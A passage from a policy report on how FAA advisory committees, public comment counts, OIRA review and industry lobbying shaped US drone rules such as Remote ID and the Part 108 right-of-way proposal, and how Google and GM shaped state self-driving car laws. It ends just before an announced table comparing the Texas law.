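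The second of these is the hardest to reconcile with the original calculation. Under the 2021 rule, heavier drones that fly over people must not cause worse injuries than a rigid object that transfers 11 foot-pounds of energy to a person, or 25 foot-pounds in a more restricted category. The task force's 80 joules is about 59 foot-pounds. The figures are not directly comparable, because a real drone bends or breaks when it hits someone and transfers only part of its energy. Still, a 250-gram drone falling at the speed the task force calculated might fail the test for heavier drones, which the rule does not require it to take.

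It is debatable whether the FAA betrayed the task force's trust. The members who thought 250 grams was too low had reason to fear that the agency would use the threshold to restrict all heavier drones, but the FAA has mostly used it to exempt lighter drones from requirements. Manufacturers responded to the incentive, and in 2019 DJI released a 249-gram drone. But the members had derived the number in a few days, without any data on aircraft collisions, and it became a general boundary for which drones count as harmless. In January 2025 a small drone damaged the wing of a firefighting aircraft near Los Angeles, the kind of accident the members had been unable to include in their calculation.

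### The Remote ID committee

In 2017 the FAA convened a much larger committee, with 74 members, to advise on how the authorities and the public could identify a drone in flight. According to the News Media Coalition, a group of news organisations that took part, the members included federal, state and local governments, police, manufacturers, software developers and drone operators.

The members could not agree about hobbyists. The ban on rules for model aircraft was still in force, and one side wanted to exempt the hobbyists it covered. The Commercial Drone Alliance dissented. Its members had a clear commercial interest in the question, because a delivery company gains much less from identifying its own drones if the hobby drones around them remain anonymous. The News Media Coalition also dissented, but it wanted stronger protection for journalists, who do not want officials to follow their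 drones, and lighter duties to notify the authorities and keep records.

Because the members were divided, the FAA could find support in the committee's work for more than one answer. A year later, Congress removed the main legal obstacle by repealing the ban on FAA rules for model aircraft, and the final rule covered hobbyists. The 2017 committee may have helped work out the technical options, but it did not decide who had to comply.

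### The vote on flight beyond visual line of sight

The FAA chartered the BVLOS committee in June 2021, and the committee reported on 10 March 2022. Six dissenting members wrote in a joint letter that it had 89 members. Commercial UAV News' *General Aviation's Position on the Release of the FAA BVLOS Report* accounts for 86 members: 44 concurred with the report as written, 20 concurred with comments, 10 did not concur, 4 abstained and 8 did not submit a ballot. JD Supra's *BVLOS Drone Operations Just Routine* gives the same figures.

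The published letters identify the ten who did not concur. Five were associations from manned aviation and aerospace: AOPA, ALPA, HAI, the Aerospace Industries Association and the General Aviation Manufacturers Association. They signed a joint letter with the company Praxis Aerospace Concepts. The aircraft maker Airbus dissented separately, as did three civil liberties groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and EPIC.

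Manned aviation's main objection was to a change in which aircraft must give way. Under existing rules, every pilot must look out for and avoid other aircraft, and the less manoeuvrable aircraft generally has priority, so an aeroplane gives way to a balloon. The committee recommended giving low-flying drones priority over any manned aircraft that was not broadcasting its position electronically. Near structures, in what the report called shielded areas, drones would have priority over all manned aircraft.

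AOPA wrote in its letter of dissent that this moved the risk onto pilots who were flying legally and might not know about it. More than 108,000 general aviation aircraft carried the broadcasting equipment, but many ultralights, balloons and powered parachutes could not, because they lack an electrical system or cannot take the weight. HAI argued that a right of way is useless to a pilot who has not seen the other aircraft. It also complained that the idea of a shielded area had started sensibly, with flights under bridges, but had grown until it might include the surroundings of almost any object on the ground.

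ALPA attached to its dissent an experiment by Ryan Wallace of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University and his colleagues, in which ten pilots made landing approaches with a small drone nearby. The pilots knew about the drone, yet they saw it in only 12 of 40 approaches, and in only 3 of 22 when it was hovering. By AOPA's account, the committee's leaders used the same weakness to support the opposite conclusion. They reasoned that if pilots are bad at spotting other aircraft, looking out cannot be what prevents collisions at low altitude, so the real protection must be that few aircraft fly there. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much traffic there is near the ground. HAI said that many committee members believed "there's nobody operating down there anyway", but that helicopters make thousands of flights a year there for utility, patrol and construction work alone.

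The two sides also disagreed about drone size. The committee set an upper limit of 800,000 foot-pounds of kinetic energy, which ALPA interpreted as allowing drones of about 1,320 pounds. ALPA wanted a limit of 55 pounds and said the working group had produced no safety data for the higher limit. The committee had based the higher limit on an analogy with light sport aircraft, a class of small manned aeroplane.

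The 20 members who concurred with comments were also divided. ASTM International, which publishes technical standards, said it could not endorse the right-of-way change but supported the report as a whole. Iris Automation, a drone company, rejected the same recommendation and said that every user of the airspace has a duty to avoid collisions. The Commercial Drone Alliance and Zipline thought the report too timid and described it as a compromise, and the Alliance wanted deadlines for the government to act on it. So more members opposed the right-of-way change than the ten who refused to concur, and the 64 who voted in favour agreed less about what should happen next than their number suggests.

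### Complaints about the process

The dissenters also said the chairs had handled disagreement unfairly. AOPA said a small group drawn from several working groups had agreed on shared responsibility for avoiding collisions and on shielded areas. The working group on flight rules approved the small group's text, but according to AOPA the committee's leaders dismissed it and substituted their own recommendations. ALPA said it had objected to successive drafts and was repeatedly told that the existing wording represented "the general consensus". It asked the chairs to mark disputed recommendations in the body of the report, and they refused. ALPA also complained that each member could join only one working group.

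These accounts come from members who lost, and the winners disagreed. Aloft, a drone software company with a seat on the committee, wrote that the recommendations reflected the views of most members, and that it did not blame "legacy aviation groups" for defending their own views. But the News Media Coalition, which supported the report, made a complaint similar to the losing members'. Its only objection was to a sentence claiming general consensus for considering new privacy laws, because it said no such consensus had existed. The privacy groups, which wanted those protections, complained that the report left out their recommendations.

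EFF's letter made the broadest criticism: "Industry representatives led the ARC, set its agenda, and dominated in numbers." EFF wanted operators to disclose what data their drones collect, and objected that the report made privacy practices voluntary. It added that much of the discussion was so technical that people from outside aviation could not tell when a technical choice had consequences for policy. EFF praised the FAA's staff for trying to help, and suggested that the agency hold a separate process for privacy and community groups.

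HAI welcomed the diversity of the members but said that they "did not reflect a balanced representation" of manned and unmanned aviation. The membership figures support this, at least for the five manned aviation and aerospace associations that dissented, which held a fifth of the seats on the 2015 task force but about 6% on the BVLOS committee. The FAA had added many organisations that wanted to use drones, such as electric utilities, a railway and an insurance company, along with more drone makers and operators.

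### When membership decided the outcome

A different balance of members would probably not have changed the BVLOS vote. A fifth of the seats would have given the five associations about 17 votes out of 86, well short of a majority. If AOPA's account is accurate, the choice of chairs mattered more, because manned aviation representatives won an acceptable compromise in a working group but lost it when the leaders wrote the final text. Nobody outside the committee can check that account without the working group's drafts.

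Committee membership seems to have mattered very little on privacy. Three civil liberties groups had seats and got almost nothing they asked for. The FAA had already stated in its 2021 rule on flights over people that privacy was outside its mission, so even a committee full of privacy advocates would have had to persuade the agency that it had the power to act.

Membership had its clearest effect in 2015. The FAA was in a hurry, had no weight limit of its own, and did not publish a proposal that groups outside the task force could comment on. With only drone makers on the task force, the limit might well have been a kilogram or more, and with only pilots' groups there might have been no exemption.

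The BVLOS committee had less control over what followed, because three years of drafting, a new statute and a new administration came between its report and the FAA's proposal. Yet the rule the FAA proposed in August 2025 would cover drones of up to 1,320 pounds and give them right of way over many aircraft that do not broadcast their position. Both provisions are close to what the committee's majority had recommended over the objections of AOPA, ALPA and HAI. The FAA may have favored them from the start, since it chartered the committee to make BVLOS flight routine and chose its members.

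## What public comments and White House review change

The FAA's BVLOS proposal of August 2025 then went out for public comment, and the final version went to OIRA, the White House's regulatory office. That rule is still unfinished, but two earlier drone rules, Part 107 (for small drones kept within sight) and Remote ID, went through the same steps. Both changed between draft and final text, and the drone associations did not always like the changes.

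### Part 107 and its waivers

The FAA published its draft of Part 107 in February 2015 and received more than 4,000 comments. The draft required drones under 55 pounds to fly within the operator's sight, in daylight, away from bystanders and below 500 feet. Amazon and the Small UAV Coalition objected most to the sight limit, because a delivery drone that must stay in view of its operator saves little money compared with a van.

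The FAA kept the sight limit in its final rule of June 2016, but it let operators apply for a waiver of that limit and most of the rule's other limits if they could show that a flight would be safe. It presented waivers as a way to accommodate new technology until it could write further rules. The coalition had wanted more, and it cannot take sole credit for the waiver because railways and utilities wanted the same flexibility for inspections.

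The group's best-known members also gained little from the waiver. The FAA ruled out waivers for carrying other people's goods beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) for payment, which Amazon Prime Air and Google's Wing planned to do. Both had to become certified air carriers, under rules meant for small airlines. The waiver mostly helped police and fire departments and firms that inspect, survey or film. By December 2025 the FAA had approved more than 1,000 BVLOS waivers, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Transforming Aviation* (2026).

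Other changes had little to do with the associations. The FAA lowered the ceiling from 500 to 400 feet, to leave a gap below manned aircraft, and cut the minimum age of operators from 17 to 16. It did not allow routine flights at night and over people until another rule in 2021. By 2025 AUVSI was complaining about the system that Part 107 had created. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, AUVSI's first response to the new proposal, described the waivers and exemptions as a "patchwork" that had limited the industry's growth.

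### Why the FAA dropped network identification

The draft Remote ID rule, published on December 31, 2019, included two ways for a drone to identify itself. In broadcast identification, the drone sends its identity, its position and its operator's position by short-range radio, which people nearby can pick up on a phone. In network identification, the drone or its controller sends the same information over the internet to a private service supplier, so officials can look it up from anywhere.

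The FAA proposed that most drones should broadcast their identity and location by radio and send them over the internet. It also proposed a simpler class of drone that would use only the internet and stay within 400 feet of its operator. Hobbyists whose aircraft could do neither would have to fly at fixed sites approved by the FAA.

The FAA received more than 53,000 comments, many of them from hobbyists. Commenters objected to paying for data plans and subscriptions, to being able to fly only where there was mobile coverage, and to having private companies store their flight records. In the final rule of January 2021, the FAA dropped the network requirement but kept the broadcast requirement. Owners of older drones could attach a broadcast module instead of replacing them.

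The FAA cited both the comments and unforeseen technical problems as reasons. It said the problems had emerged in work by eight companies, including Amazon, Wing, Intel and T-Mobile, which it had chosen in May 2020 to work out how the service suppliers would operate.

Drone companies disagreed about network identification. DJI, which sold many of the drones that hobbyists flew, had opposed making it compulsory. Wing wanted it and criticised the final rule, arguing that broadcast alone would let people nearby follow a delivery to a customer's home. Wing also had a commercial interest, since the draft would have created a market for the services it was helping to design.

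Comments and technical trouble both pushed the FAA to drop the network requirement, so it is hard to separate their effects. But many of the hobbyists who opposed that requirement also opposed the broadcast requirement, which the FAA kept. A large number of objections was therefore not enough by itself, and the network requirement might well have survived if the companies' work had gone smoothly. Hobbyists did win some smaller changes: they could keep using one registration number for all their aircraft, and clubs could apply for fixed sites at any time instead of only in the first year.

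Tyler Brennan, who owned RaceDayQuads, a shop selling parts for racing drones, challenged the rule in the federal appeals court in Washington. He argued that it amounted to tracking people without a warrant. He also complained that the FAA had talked privately with industry, including the eight companies, without giving the public a chance to respond.

The court rejected the whole challenge in July 2022. It held that people who fly drones in the open generally can't expect their location during the flight to stay private, though it allowed for later cases about particular uses of the data. It also found that the private contacts didn't justify striking down the rule.

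That second finding does not settle whether the contacts influenced the FAA. A court reviewing a rule asks whether the agency's conduct was unlawful and harmed the challenger, but companies can influence an agency lawfully and without such harm. Here, the private work with the companies seems to have helped Brennan's side, because it gave the FAA a reason to drop the part of the draft that hobbyists disliked most.

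### Who gives way under Part 108

Part 107 requires a drone to give way to every other aircraft, but Part 108, the proposed BVLOS rule, would require some manned aircraft to give way to drones.

The change depends on a transmitter called ADS-B Out, which broadcasts an aircraft's GPS position, altitude and speed about once a second. Aircraft must generally carry one in busy airspace, but many that fly low elsewhere do not. According to the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a notice about the proposal, a drone would have right of way over a manned aircraft except in four situations:

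- The manned aircraft is broadcasting its position by ADS-B Out or by another device that the FAA has approved.
- The two meet in Class B or C airspace, the controlled airspace around busy airports.
- The manned aircraft is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport.
- The two meet over the most densely populated places, which the FAA calls Category 5 areas.

The FAA would require drones to detect aircraft that are not broadcasting only in Class B or C airspace and over Category 5 areas.

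Suppose a balloon without a transmitter meets a delivery drone over farmland. The balloonist has to give way, but pilots are bad at seeing small drones, and a balloon can hardly steer. A receiver would not help the balloonist, because the FAA would not let Part 108 drones use ADS-B Out. The agency fears that so many transmitters would overload the frequencies, according to the aviation news service AIN (2026). The drone would not be required to carry equipment that could detect the balloon, so neither might know about the other until they were very close.

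The FAA considered requiring ADS-B Out on all manned aircraft below 500 feet but decided against it because of the cost and burden. Pilots would not have to buy a transmitter, but those without one would lose their right of way over drones in much of the country. GAO notes that the FAA lets certain defence and police flights switch off their broadcasts, and that a 2018 law stops it from requiring the equipment on some military aircraft, including fighters and bombers. Under the wording above, those aircraft would also have to yield to drones.

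Much of this comes from the BVLOS committee. The table compares the proposal with the recommendations in the committee's final report (FAA, 2022).

| Situation at low altitude | Committee, 2022 | FAA proposal, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Manned aircraft is broadcasting | Drone gives way | Drone gives way |
| Manned aircraft is not broadcasting | Manned aircraft gives way | Manned aircraft gives way, except near busy airports, during takeoff and landing, and over the densest areas |
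| Close to a structure | Manned aircraft gives way, within 100 feet of the structure | Manned aircraft gives way, for example within 50 feet of a power line |
| Devices that count | ADS-B Out or a simpler traffic beacon | ADS-B Out or another approved device |

The FAA kept the committee's basic scheme and narrowed it. The request came earlier and closely matches the result, which meets two of the conditions for showing influence, but the FAA's own preferences could also explain the result.

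AOPA, the private pilots' association, repeated two recommendations from its 2022 letter of dissent in its October 2025 comments: every drone flying beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) should be able to detect and avoid other aircraft, and right of way should still depend on manoeuvrability (AOPA, 2025). According to its own account of the comments, it also complained that the committee's industry leaders had all come from "the drone community". One of the two chairs worked for an air ambulance company, though that company had started a drone business.

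The National Agricultural Aviation Association (NAAA) called the provision on structures the most dangerous part of the proposal for crews who work at low altitude, including crop dusters, firefighters and air ambulance crews. It pointed out that near power lines a drone would have priority even over an aircraft that was broadcasting.

The FAA proposed requiring drones to have a backup power source, as manned aircraft do. Liz Forro, policy director of the Commercial Drone Alliance, told Commercial UAV News that a second battery was unrealistic for a drone under 55 pounds. The Alliance also objected to how much of the flying the FAA wanted drones to do automatically. Both requirements would cost its members money, so the FAA had not simply adopted the Alliance's preferences.

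### About 3,100 comments, not a million

Press reports put the number of comments on the proposal at more than 1 million (Daleo, *Pilots Express Concerns With Part 108 Drone Proposal*) and roughly 1.9 million (Ambrose, *Rulemaking Watch*). These figures come from the Federal Register, the government's official daily journal, where the proposal's entry (FAA, 2025) showed 1,025,014 comments in January 2026.

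The FAA counted about 3,100 comments in the notice it published that same month. The numbering of the docket, the public file for the rule, supports that count. A memo the FAA added in mid-January is numbered 3130. If the system numbers items in order, the docket then held just over 3,100, and only about 30 were the agency's supporting documents.

The larger figure probably comes from how the government's comment website counts comments. Anyone who attaches a file can state how many people it represents, and the site adds that number to the total. Present of Coding's *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (2026) reports a July 2026 test of this on an unrelated notice about public land, which had 310 comments. The test entry was 999,999, the highest number the form accepts, and the next day the total was over a million. One such entry would account for all but about 25,000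 of the drone figure. That remainder is still eight times the FAA's count, so if this is what happened, somebody else must have entered a large number too.

The number of comments affects the timetable. The FAA had fewer to answer than it had for Part 107, and a small fraction of the number for Remote ID. Ambrose, using the incorrect figure of 1.9 million, thought the comments would give the FAA "a formidable task".

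Even an accurate count of public comments is a poor measure of opinion, because trade associations organise comments. When the FAA asked for more views in 2026, the helicopter operators' association, VAI (2026), gave its members templates so that they could file the association's comments under their own names in "just a few clicks".

### What the FAA asked in 2026

More than half of the 3,100 comments discussed right of way. Many warned that the rules would vary confusingly from place to place, and others said that equipment for detecting aircraft that don't broadcast their position was too expensive and unproven. On 6 January 2026 the FAA held two listening sessions with drone makers and industry associations. On 28 January it reopened the comment period for 14 days.

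The FAA asked the public seven questions, all about devices that would make manned aircraft electronically visible, which is known as electronic conspicuity. It asked which portable devices existed, how soon others could reach the market, what standard they should meet and whether they should warn the pilot of a fault. It did not ask whether manned aircraft should have to give way, and it said it would disregard comments on anything beyond its questions. It also wrote that commenters who wanted drones to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position had not solved the practical problems others had raised. The FAA already seemed to be leaning towards having more pilots carry a device.

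The table gives the main positions, mostly as Ambrose reported them. AOPA's are from October 2025.

| Group | What it asked for |
|---|---|
| Small UAV Coalition | Below 500 feet, manned aircraft should keep priority only if they carry ADS-B Out or an equivalent |
| Commercial Drone Alliance | All manned aircraft below 500 feet should carry such a device, and drones should yield to those that do |
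| AUVSI | One common standard for the devices, derived from ADS-B, with several accepted ways for drones to avoid collisions |
| VAI | Practical devices that work with one another, enforceable standards, and overlapping means of detection |
| AOPA | Keep the existing right-of-way rules, and make drones detect every aircraft |

The Small UAV Coalition's and the Commercial Drone Alliance's plans would have similar effects, since both would have almost every low-flying pilot buy a device. The difference matters to balloonists, paraglider pilots and others who say they cannot practically carry one. They would lose priority under the coalition's plan, while the Alliance's would bar them from flying below 500 feet unless the FAA exempted them.

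Drone companies disagreed about whether drones should have to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position. Amazon Prime Air, which already flies with detection equipment, said it was essential for every Part 108 drone and also helps detect birds and kites. Wing, which flies much lighter drones, opposed a general requirement because it would add weight and complexity. Both companies had helped found the Small UAV Coalition, but each wanted the rule that suited its own aircraft. Amazon would also gain if its competitors had to pay for equipment it had already developed. AUVSI left room for both positions by asking the FAA to accept a mix of measures, including sensors on the ground, limits on where drones fly, and parachutes.

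VAI's answer was milder than its 2025 comments, which warned that the rule would "create—not mitigate" the risk of a collision, according to VAI's *Part 108*. VAI (2026) described the advantages of portable devices such as the SkyEcho, which cost relatively little and can be moved between aircraft. It also wanted drones to have layers of protection from the first day, according to VAI's *Deadline TODAY*. Its members would have reason to welcome a cheap device that let them keep their right of way. But the FAA had asked only about devices, so VAI's helpful answers do not show that it had accepted the change.

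ALPA, the airline pilots' union, still strongly opposed moving the duty to avoid collisions from drone operators to pilots. It also warned that another cockpit alarm could distract pilots, or make them so confident in the device that they looked outside less.

AOPA had asked for a new proposal with revised wording for its members to criticise. The FAA instead reopened comments on the existing text for two weeks. It had already refused requests from an individual and a balloon company to extend the first comment period. In *Last Day to Comment on Part 108 BVLOS Drone Rule*, Ryan quotes the agency's explanation that an executive order required a final rule within 240 days. That deadline fell at the start of February 2026, while the reopened docket was still taking comments. AVweb reported in *FAA Declines Extension for Part 108 Comment Period* that the FAA also refused to extend the second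 period.

### The GAO report

GAO published its report on 4 February 2026, in the middle of the reopened comment period. Congress had asked for it in the 2024 Act. GAO interviewed about two dozen organisations and officials from several agencies, and examined the BVLOS waivers the FAA had approved.

It found that every existing kind of detection equipment, including cameras, microphones and radar, had been good enough for at least one waiver. Most waivers, however, relied on ADS-B In, a receiver that picks up the broadcasts of other aircraft. Many drones therefore already fly beyond their operators' sight with no way to detect an aircraft that isn't broadcasting. Part 108 would still allow this in most airspace, and would also make the aircraft that isn't broadcasting responsible for giving way.

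Drone companies told GAO that ADS-B worked better than sensors or radar. General aviation groups said the safest arrangement for now was ADS-B plus another technology to detect aircraft that do not broadcast. Some interviewees said extra equipment makes a drone heavier, which creates other risks. GAO chose its interviewees partly from the BVLOS committee, so their views divided much as they did there.

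The FAA wants drones and manned aircraft eventually to exchange their positions in both directions, which ADS-B cannot do for drones. GAO's main criticism was that the FAA had not assigned responsibilities for this work or set technical milestones. It recommended that the FAA do both, and the Department of Transportation agreed. A two-way system would make the dispute over right of way matter much less, because each aircraft would know where the other was, but until it exists the FAA has to decide who takes the risk.

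GAO looked only at drones under 55 pounds, but the proposal covers drones of up to 1,320 pounds. GAO's findings on detection are therefore of little use for assessing the largest ones, which would do the most damage in a collision.

### Review at the White House

The FAA sent the final rule to OIRA on 10 July 2026, without the new proposal that AOPA had wanted. The public can no longer comment, but outside groups can still meet OIRA's officials. A public log lists who attends these meetings and includes any papers they hand over. It has no minutes, so it can show that an association lobbied, and sometimes what it asked for, but not how the officials responded.

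The associations had already contacted the FAA directly. The docket lists a July 2024 letter from AUVSI to the FAA's administrator, a letter from Ellman of the Commercial Drone Alliance, replies to both, and a memo on a meeting with the Alliance after the proposal came out. It also lists meetings with the European aviation regulator and two Native American nations. The list is evidence of access, and the FAA did at least put these contacts on the record, which Brennan had accused it of failing to do for Remote ID.

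The executive order that governs these reviews gives OIRA 90 days. Its director can add 30 more, and the review can take longer if the head of the agency asks. The review had lasted 150 days by the statutory deadline of 7 December 2026. *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the rule was still at OIRA the next morning.

AUVSI had called on the administration that Monday to publish the rule, along with a companion rule, Part 146, for companies that provide traffic services to drones. AUVSI vice president Scott Shtofman said that "operators have built their plans around it". He also wanted a smooth transition for companies that already hold waivers. Those companies have much to lose if the new rule requires more than their waivers did, so the industry now has an interest in protecting the waivers it once used as a workaround.

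Nobody outside the government knows whether the right-of-way change has survived. Ambrose expected the FAA to confirm that manned aircraft have priority, at least in low airspace they share with drones, and to add some requirement for electronic conspicuity. The record should eventually show at which stage any change was made. When an agency publishes a major rule, it has to release the draft it sent to OIRA and identify the changes OIRA suggested. Anyone can then compare the proposal of August 2025 with the draft of July 2026, which followed the public comments, and with the final text.

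## How companies and their associations wrote state self-driving laws

States control traffic law, so self-driving car companies, unlike drone companies, had to begin with state governments. Nevada passed the first state law on self-driving cars in 2011. Florida, California and Michigan followed by the end of 2013, according to Gosselin (2015), while 18 other states considered bills without passing them. In April 2024 Kentucky became the 25th state with a law that lets companies deploy the vehicles, according to the RealClearPolicy opinion piece *25 States Have Autonomous Vehicle Laws* (2024). Other counts differ because some include states that allow only testing or that rely on a governor's executive order.

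Most of these laws turn on six questions:

- Who is the driver? Traffic law assumes a human one, so a state has to decide who gets the ticket when software is driving. It can name the software, its maker or the vehicle's owner.
- Must a person be aboard, ready to take over?
- What permission or proof does a company need? Some states review an application and issue a permit. Others accept self-certification, meaning the company's own statement that it meets the conditions.
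- Who may operate the vehicles: any company, or only those that build cars?
- Who pays after a crash?
- May cities add their own rules?

Companies that make only the driving software want different rules from companies that build whole cars, and in 2017 this brought General Motors (GM) into conflict with the Self-Driving Coalition.

### Google in Nevada and California

Google's engineers believed that driverless cars were almost certainly illegal, according to *How Google got states to legalize driverless cars* (Pritchard, 2014). But the legal scholar Ryan Calo wrote in *Nevada Governor Signs Driverless Car Bill Into Law* (2011) that he knew of no law against them. Google had a reason to want a law either way, because it feared that legislators who first took up the subject after a bad accident could set the technology back by years.

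In January 2011 David Goldwater, a Nevada legislator turned lobbyist, met a leader of Google's self-driving project at a trade show in Las Vegas. He suggested that Google start in Nevada, where the legislature prefers light regulation, and Google hired him. The Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Assembly Committee on Transportation* (2011) record his presentation of the bill that April. The bill combined two unrelated requests, so GM's lobbyist first explained a parking scheme for electric cars, and Goldwater then explained self-driving. He told members that the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) would deal with safety, as it did for every other kind of licence. Members asked who would set the insurance requirements and whether the DMV would have to run the tests itself. One asked whether the industry would commit to developing the technology in Nevada, and Goldwater did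 not promise this.

The bill passed by 36 votes to 6 in one chamber and 20 to 1 in the other. It left most of the six questions to the DMV, which had a few months to write rules on a technology its staff did not know. David Estrada, legal director of Google X, Google's experimental projects division, travelled to Carson City for the drafting meetings. Bruce Breslow, who ran the DMV, credited Estrada's suggestions with making the rules much shorter and less onerous. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who attended one session, told Pritchard that "it wasn't always clear who was leading". He saw Google's representatives, rather than DMV staff, respond to the carmakers' suggestions.

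This is unusually good evidence of influence, because the regulator himself described what the company changed. It doesn't show that the rules were worse for the public. Breslow had been fascinated by driverless cars since seeing an exhibit at the 1964 World's Fair, and might have written permissive rules without Google's help, though probably not such short ones.

Google worked with California state senator Alex Padilla, who told colleagues that Nevada had already acted and that their state risked losing jobs. The Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, then the carmakers' association, objected that its members could be liable when Google's equipment failed on one of their cars. Trial lawyers wanted the carmakers to stay liable, and they won. Howard Posner, the committee staffer who analysed the bill, argued against authorising cars with nobody aboard until the technology could handle it.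 Padilla declined to change that part. Posner concluded that Google was behind the refusal, but Padilla said his office had made the decisions. Governor Jerry Brown signed the bill at Google's headquarters in September 2012.

Google also had help from federal officials. The Tech Transparency Project's *Google Enlisted Obama Officials to Lobby States on Driverless Cars* draws on emails between the company and NHTSA. In January 2012, while Florida was considering its bill, a leader of Google's project offered NHTSA's chief counsel "some names" of people to talk to there. NHTSA's deputy head, Ron Medford, kept in close touch with the company and joined its self-driving division later that year. Like EPIC's documents on drones, the emails prove access to officials, but they don't show which words in a state law came from Google.

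### General Motors' bill for carmakers

GM began with its home state, Michigan, which in 2016 passed a package of bills that included the SAVe (Safe Automated Vehicle) Act. The act lets a company run a driverless ride-hailing fleet without a permit. The company certifies that it meets the conditions, notifies the state and chooses where the cars operate. In return, it must insure the cars, keep records of incidents and accept liability when the driving system is at fault.

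The Michigan Legislature's *Enrolled Senate Bill No. 996* (2016) restricted who could take part: "A person that is not a motor vehicle manufacturer may not participate". The Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Vehicle Code* (2017) limits the term "manufacturer" to companies that have "manufactured and distributed" vehicles in the country that are certified to meet federal safety standards. Google had never sold a car, so it did not qualify.

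After Google's self-driving unit, soon renamed Waymo, complained, legislators added another way to qualify as a manufacturer. A company would qualify if it had made automated vehicles in the United States that met the federal standards, driven them at least 1,000,000 miles on public roads with a test driver, and obtained $10 million of insurance. Waymo had driven enough miles, but it fitted its equipment to cars that other companies built, and the Michigan code has a separate term for such a firm, "upfitter". Smith thought the compromise was badly worded and its effect unclear. Even so, the Michigan House Fiscal Agency's *Autonomous and Self-Driving Vehicles* (2016), which analyzes the version with the compromise, lists Google and Lyft among the bills' supporters, along with GM and Ford. The Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers was neutral on the SAVe bill, although most of its members would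 have qualified under it.

GM then took the idea to other states without the compromise. By early 2017 legislators had introduced similar bills in Georgia, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts and Tennessee. Lowy (2017), in *GM bill is self-driving and self-interested*, found legislators in four states who said GM's lobbyists had asked them to sponsor one. GM lobbyist Harry Lightsey denied it, telling Lowy, "These bills aren't being introduced at GM's urging." But he said in Fox Business' *GM, Tech Industry at Loggerheads Over Self-Driving Cars* that the SAVe language, which GM regarded as a model, was circulating among legislators in at least 10 states.

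Lowy also reported that GM gave several sponsors campaign contributions of $2,000 to $3,500. The sums are small, and Mike Zalewski of Illinois and William Lamberth of Tennessee denied any connection to their bills. The prospect of jobs may have mattered more. Senator William Ferguson of Maryland said he had introduced his bill partly because he hoped GM would expand a factory near Baltimore. He later clarified that the company had not explicitly promised to.

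Lightsey defended the restriction by arguing that one unsafe operator could turn the public against the whole technology. Building cars teaches a company about crash protection and recalls, but the SAVe Act did not test whether an established carmaker's driving system worked well. In a critique titled *The SAVe Act*, the antitrust lawyers Lange, Licht and colleagues (2017) pointed out that technology companies had driven far more test miles in California than carmakers had, and that the technology companies' test drivers had needed to take over less often. They also suspected that the crash notification requirement had been written to suit systems like GM's OnStar. They complained too that the bills protected carmakers, but not their competitors, from lawsuits over modified vehicles. This complaint fits Michigan less well, because the House Fiscal Agency describes the state's protection as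 covering makers of driving systems.

The Self-Driving Coalition said the new bills "would favor one company". The dispute did not simply set technology firms against carmakers, because two of the coalition's members, Ford and Volvo, would have met the basic definition. The Drive's *GM backing bills that could block Uber, Waymo from testing self-driving cars* noted that GM was an investor in a third member, Lyft. Audi and Volkswagen, which were not members, worried that the bills would shut out cars that sometimes needed a driver. Ford had backed the Michigan package a few months earlier, so it either objected to the lack of a compromise in the new bills or deferred to its coalition partners.

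### What happened to the copies

The definition of a manufacturer varied from one bill to the next. The Georgia bills show it loosening and then disappearing.

| Text | Who could run a driverless fleet |
|---|---|
| Michigan, enacted 2016 | Firms that have "manufactured and distributed" certified vehicles, or that meet the mileage and insurance conditions |
| Tennessee and Massachusetts, as introduced | Manufacturers that have "distributed" vehicles |
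| Georgia, House Bill 248 | Motor vehicle manufacturers with fleets in set areas |
| Georgia, Senate Bill 219, as introduced | "a person engaged in the manufacture of automated driving system operated vehicles" |
| Georgia, Senate Bill 219, as enacted | No restriction to carmakers |

Lange and colleagues argued that the word "distributed" could be read to mean distributed through dealers, which would exclude even an experienced carmaker that sells directly to customers, as Tesla does.

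House Bill 248 also made the manufacturer the sole driver of its vehicles. Stanford CIS (2017) called the bill a thoughtful effort, but noted that it could have named the developer of the driving system instead. When one company builds the car and another writes the software, the carmaker would answer for the software, and the software company would have no legal standing of its own.

The rival bill, the Georgia General Assembly's *S. B. 219*, never included "distributed". By the time Georgia enacted it, the special scheme for carmakers was also gone. David Strickland, the coalition's counsel, welcomed what he called Georgia's rejection of "anti-competitive language", according to WABE's *Georgia Among First States To Allow Self-Driving Cars*. In Tennessee, Senator Mark Green had said that the disputed wording was there "to get people to join the discussion". Tennessee's 2017 law mainly sets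 conditions on the vehicle, such as insurance and the ability to obey traffic law. It counts an automated driving system as a "person" when engaged, according to The Drive's *Automated Driving Systems Are Considered People in Tennessee*.

GM's efforts in Colorado and Arizona failed before there was a bill. Colorado representative Faith Winter refused to sponsor one because she didn't want "to pick winners and losers". In Arizona, legislators met with the governor's staff, GM, Waymo, Uber, Lyft and others to discuss GM's proposal, and everyone except GM opposed it, according to state senator Bob Worsley.

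The coalition therefore seems to have been more effective at removing text than GM was at spreading it. But its task was easier, because it only had to persuade legislators not to favour one company, and Waymo and Uber were separately making the same case.

### California, Arizona and Texas

California's 2012 law left its DMV to write the rules for public use of self-driving cars. In December 2015 the agency published a draft that would have required every car to have a licensed driver, a steering wheel and pedals. Google objected, having just built prototypes without steering wheels or pedals. The 2012 law had left room for cars with nobody aboard, which was Posner's complaint about it, although the Tech Transparency Project attributes the draft's requirement to that law.

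The DMV dropped the requirement in later drafts, and since April 2018 companies have been able to apply to test and deploy cars with nobody in them. This matched Google's earlier request. The other likely explanations for the change are hard to separate from Google's role. In February 2016 NHTSA accepted that software could be the "driver" under federal rules, which weakened the case for California's draft, but it was replying to a letter from Google. California also risked losing companies to other states. When its DMV revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars in December 2016, Uber moved them to Arizona.

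Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, invited testing by executive order in 2015. On 1 March 2018 he signed a second order, which allowed cars with nobody aboard if the company certified that they met a few conditions. Seventeen days later an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, and Ducey then suspended Uber's testing. MultiState's *Autonomous Vehicles* wrongly places the second order after the crash.

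Texas passed its law in 2017. The table compares it with the Michigan and California rules.

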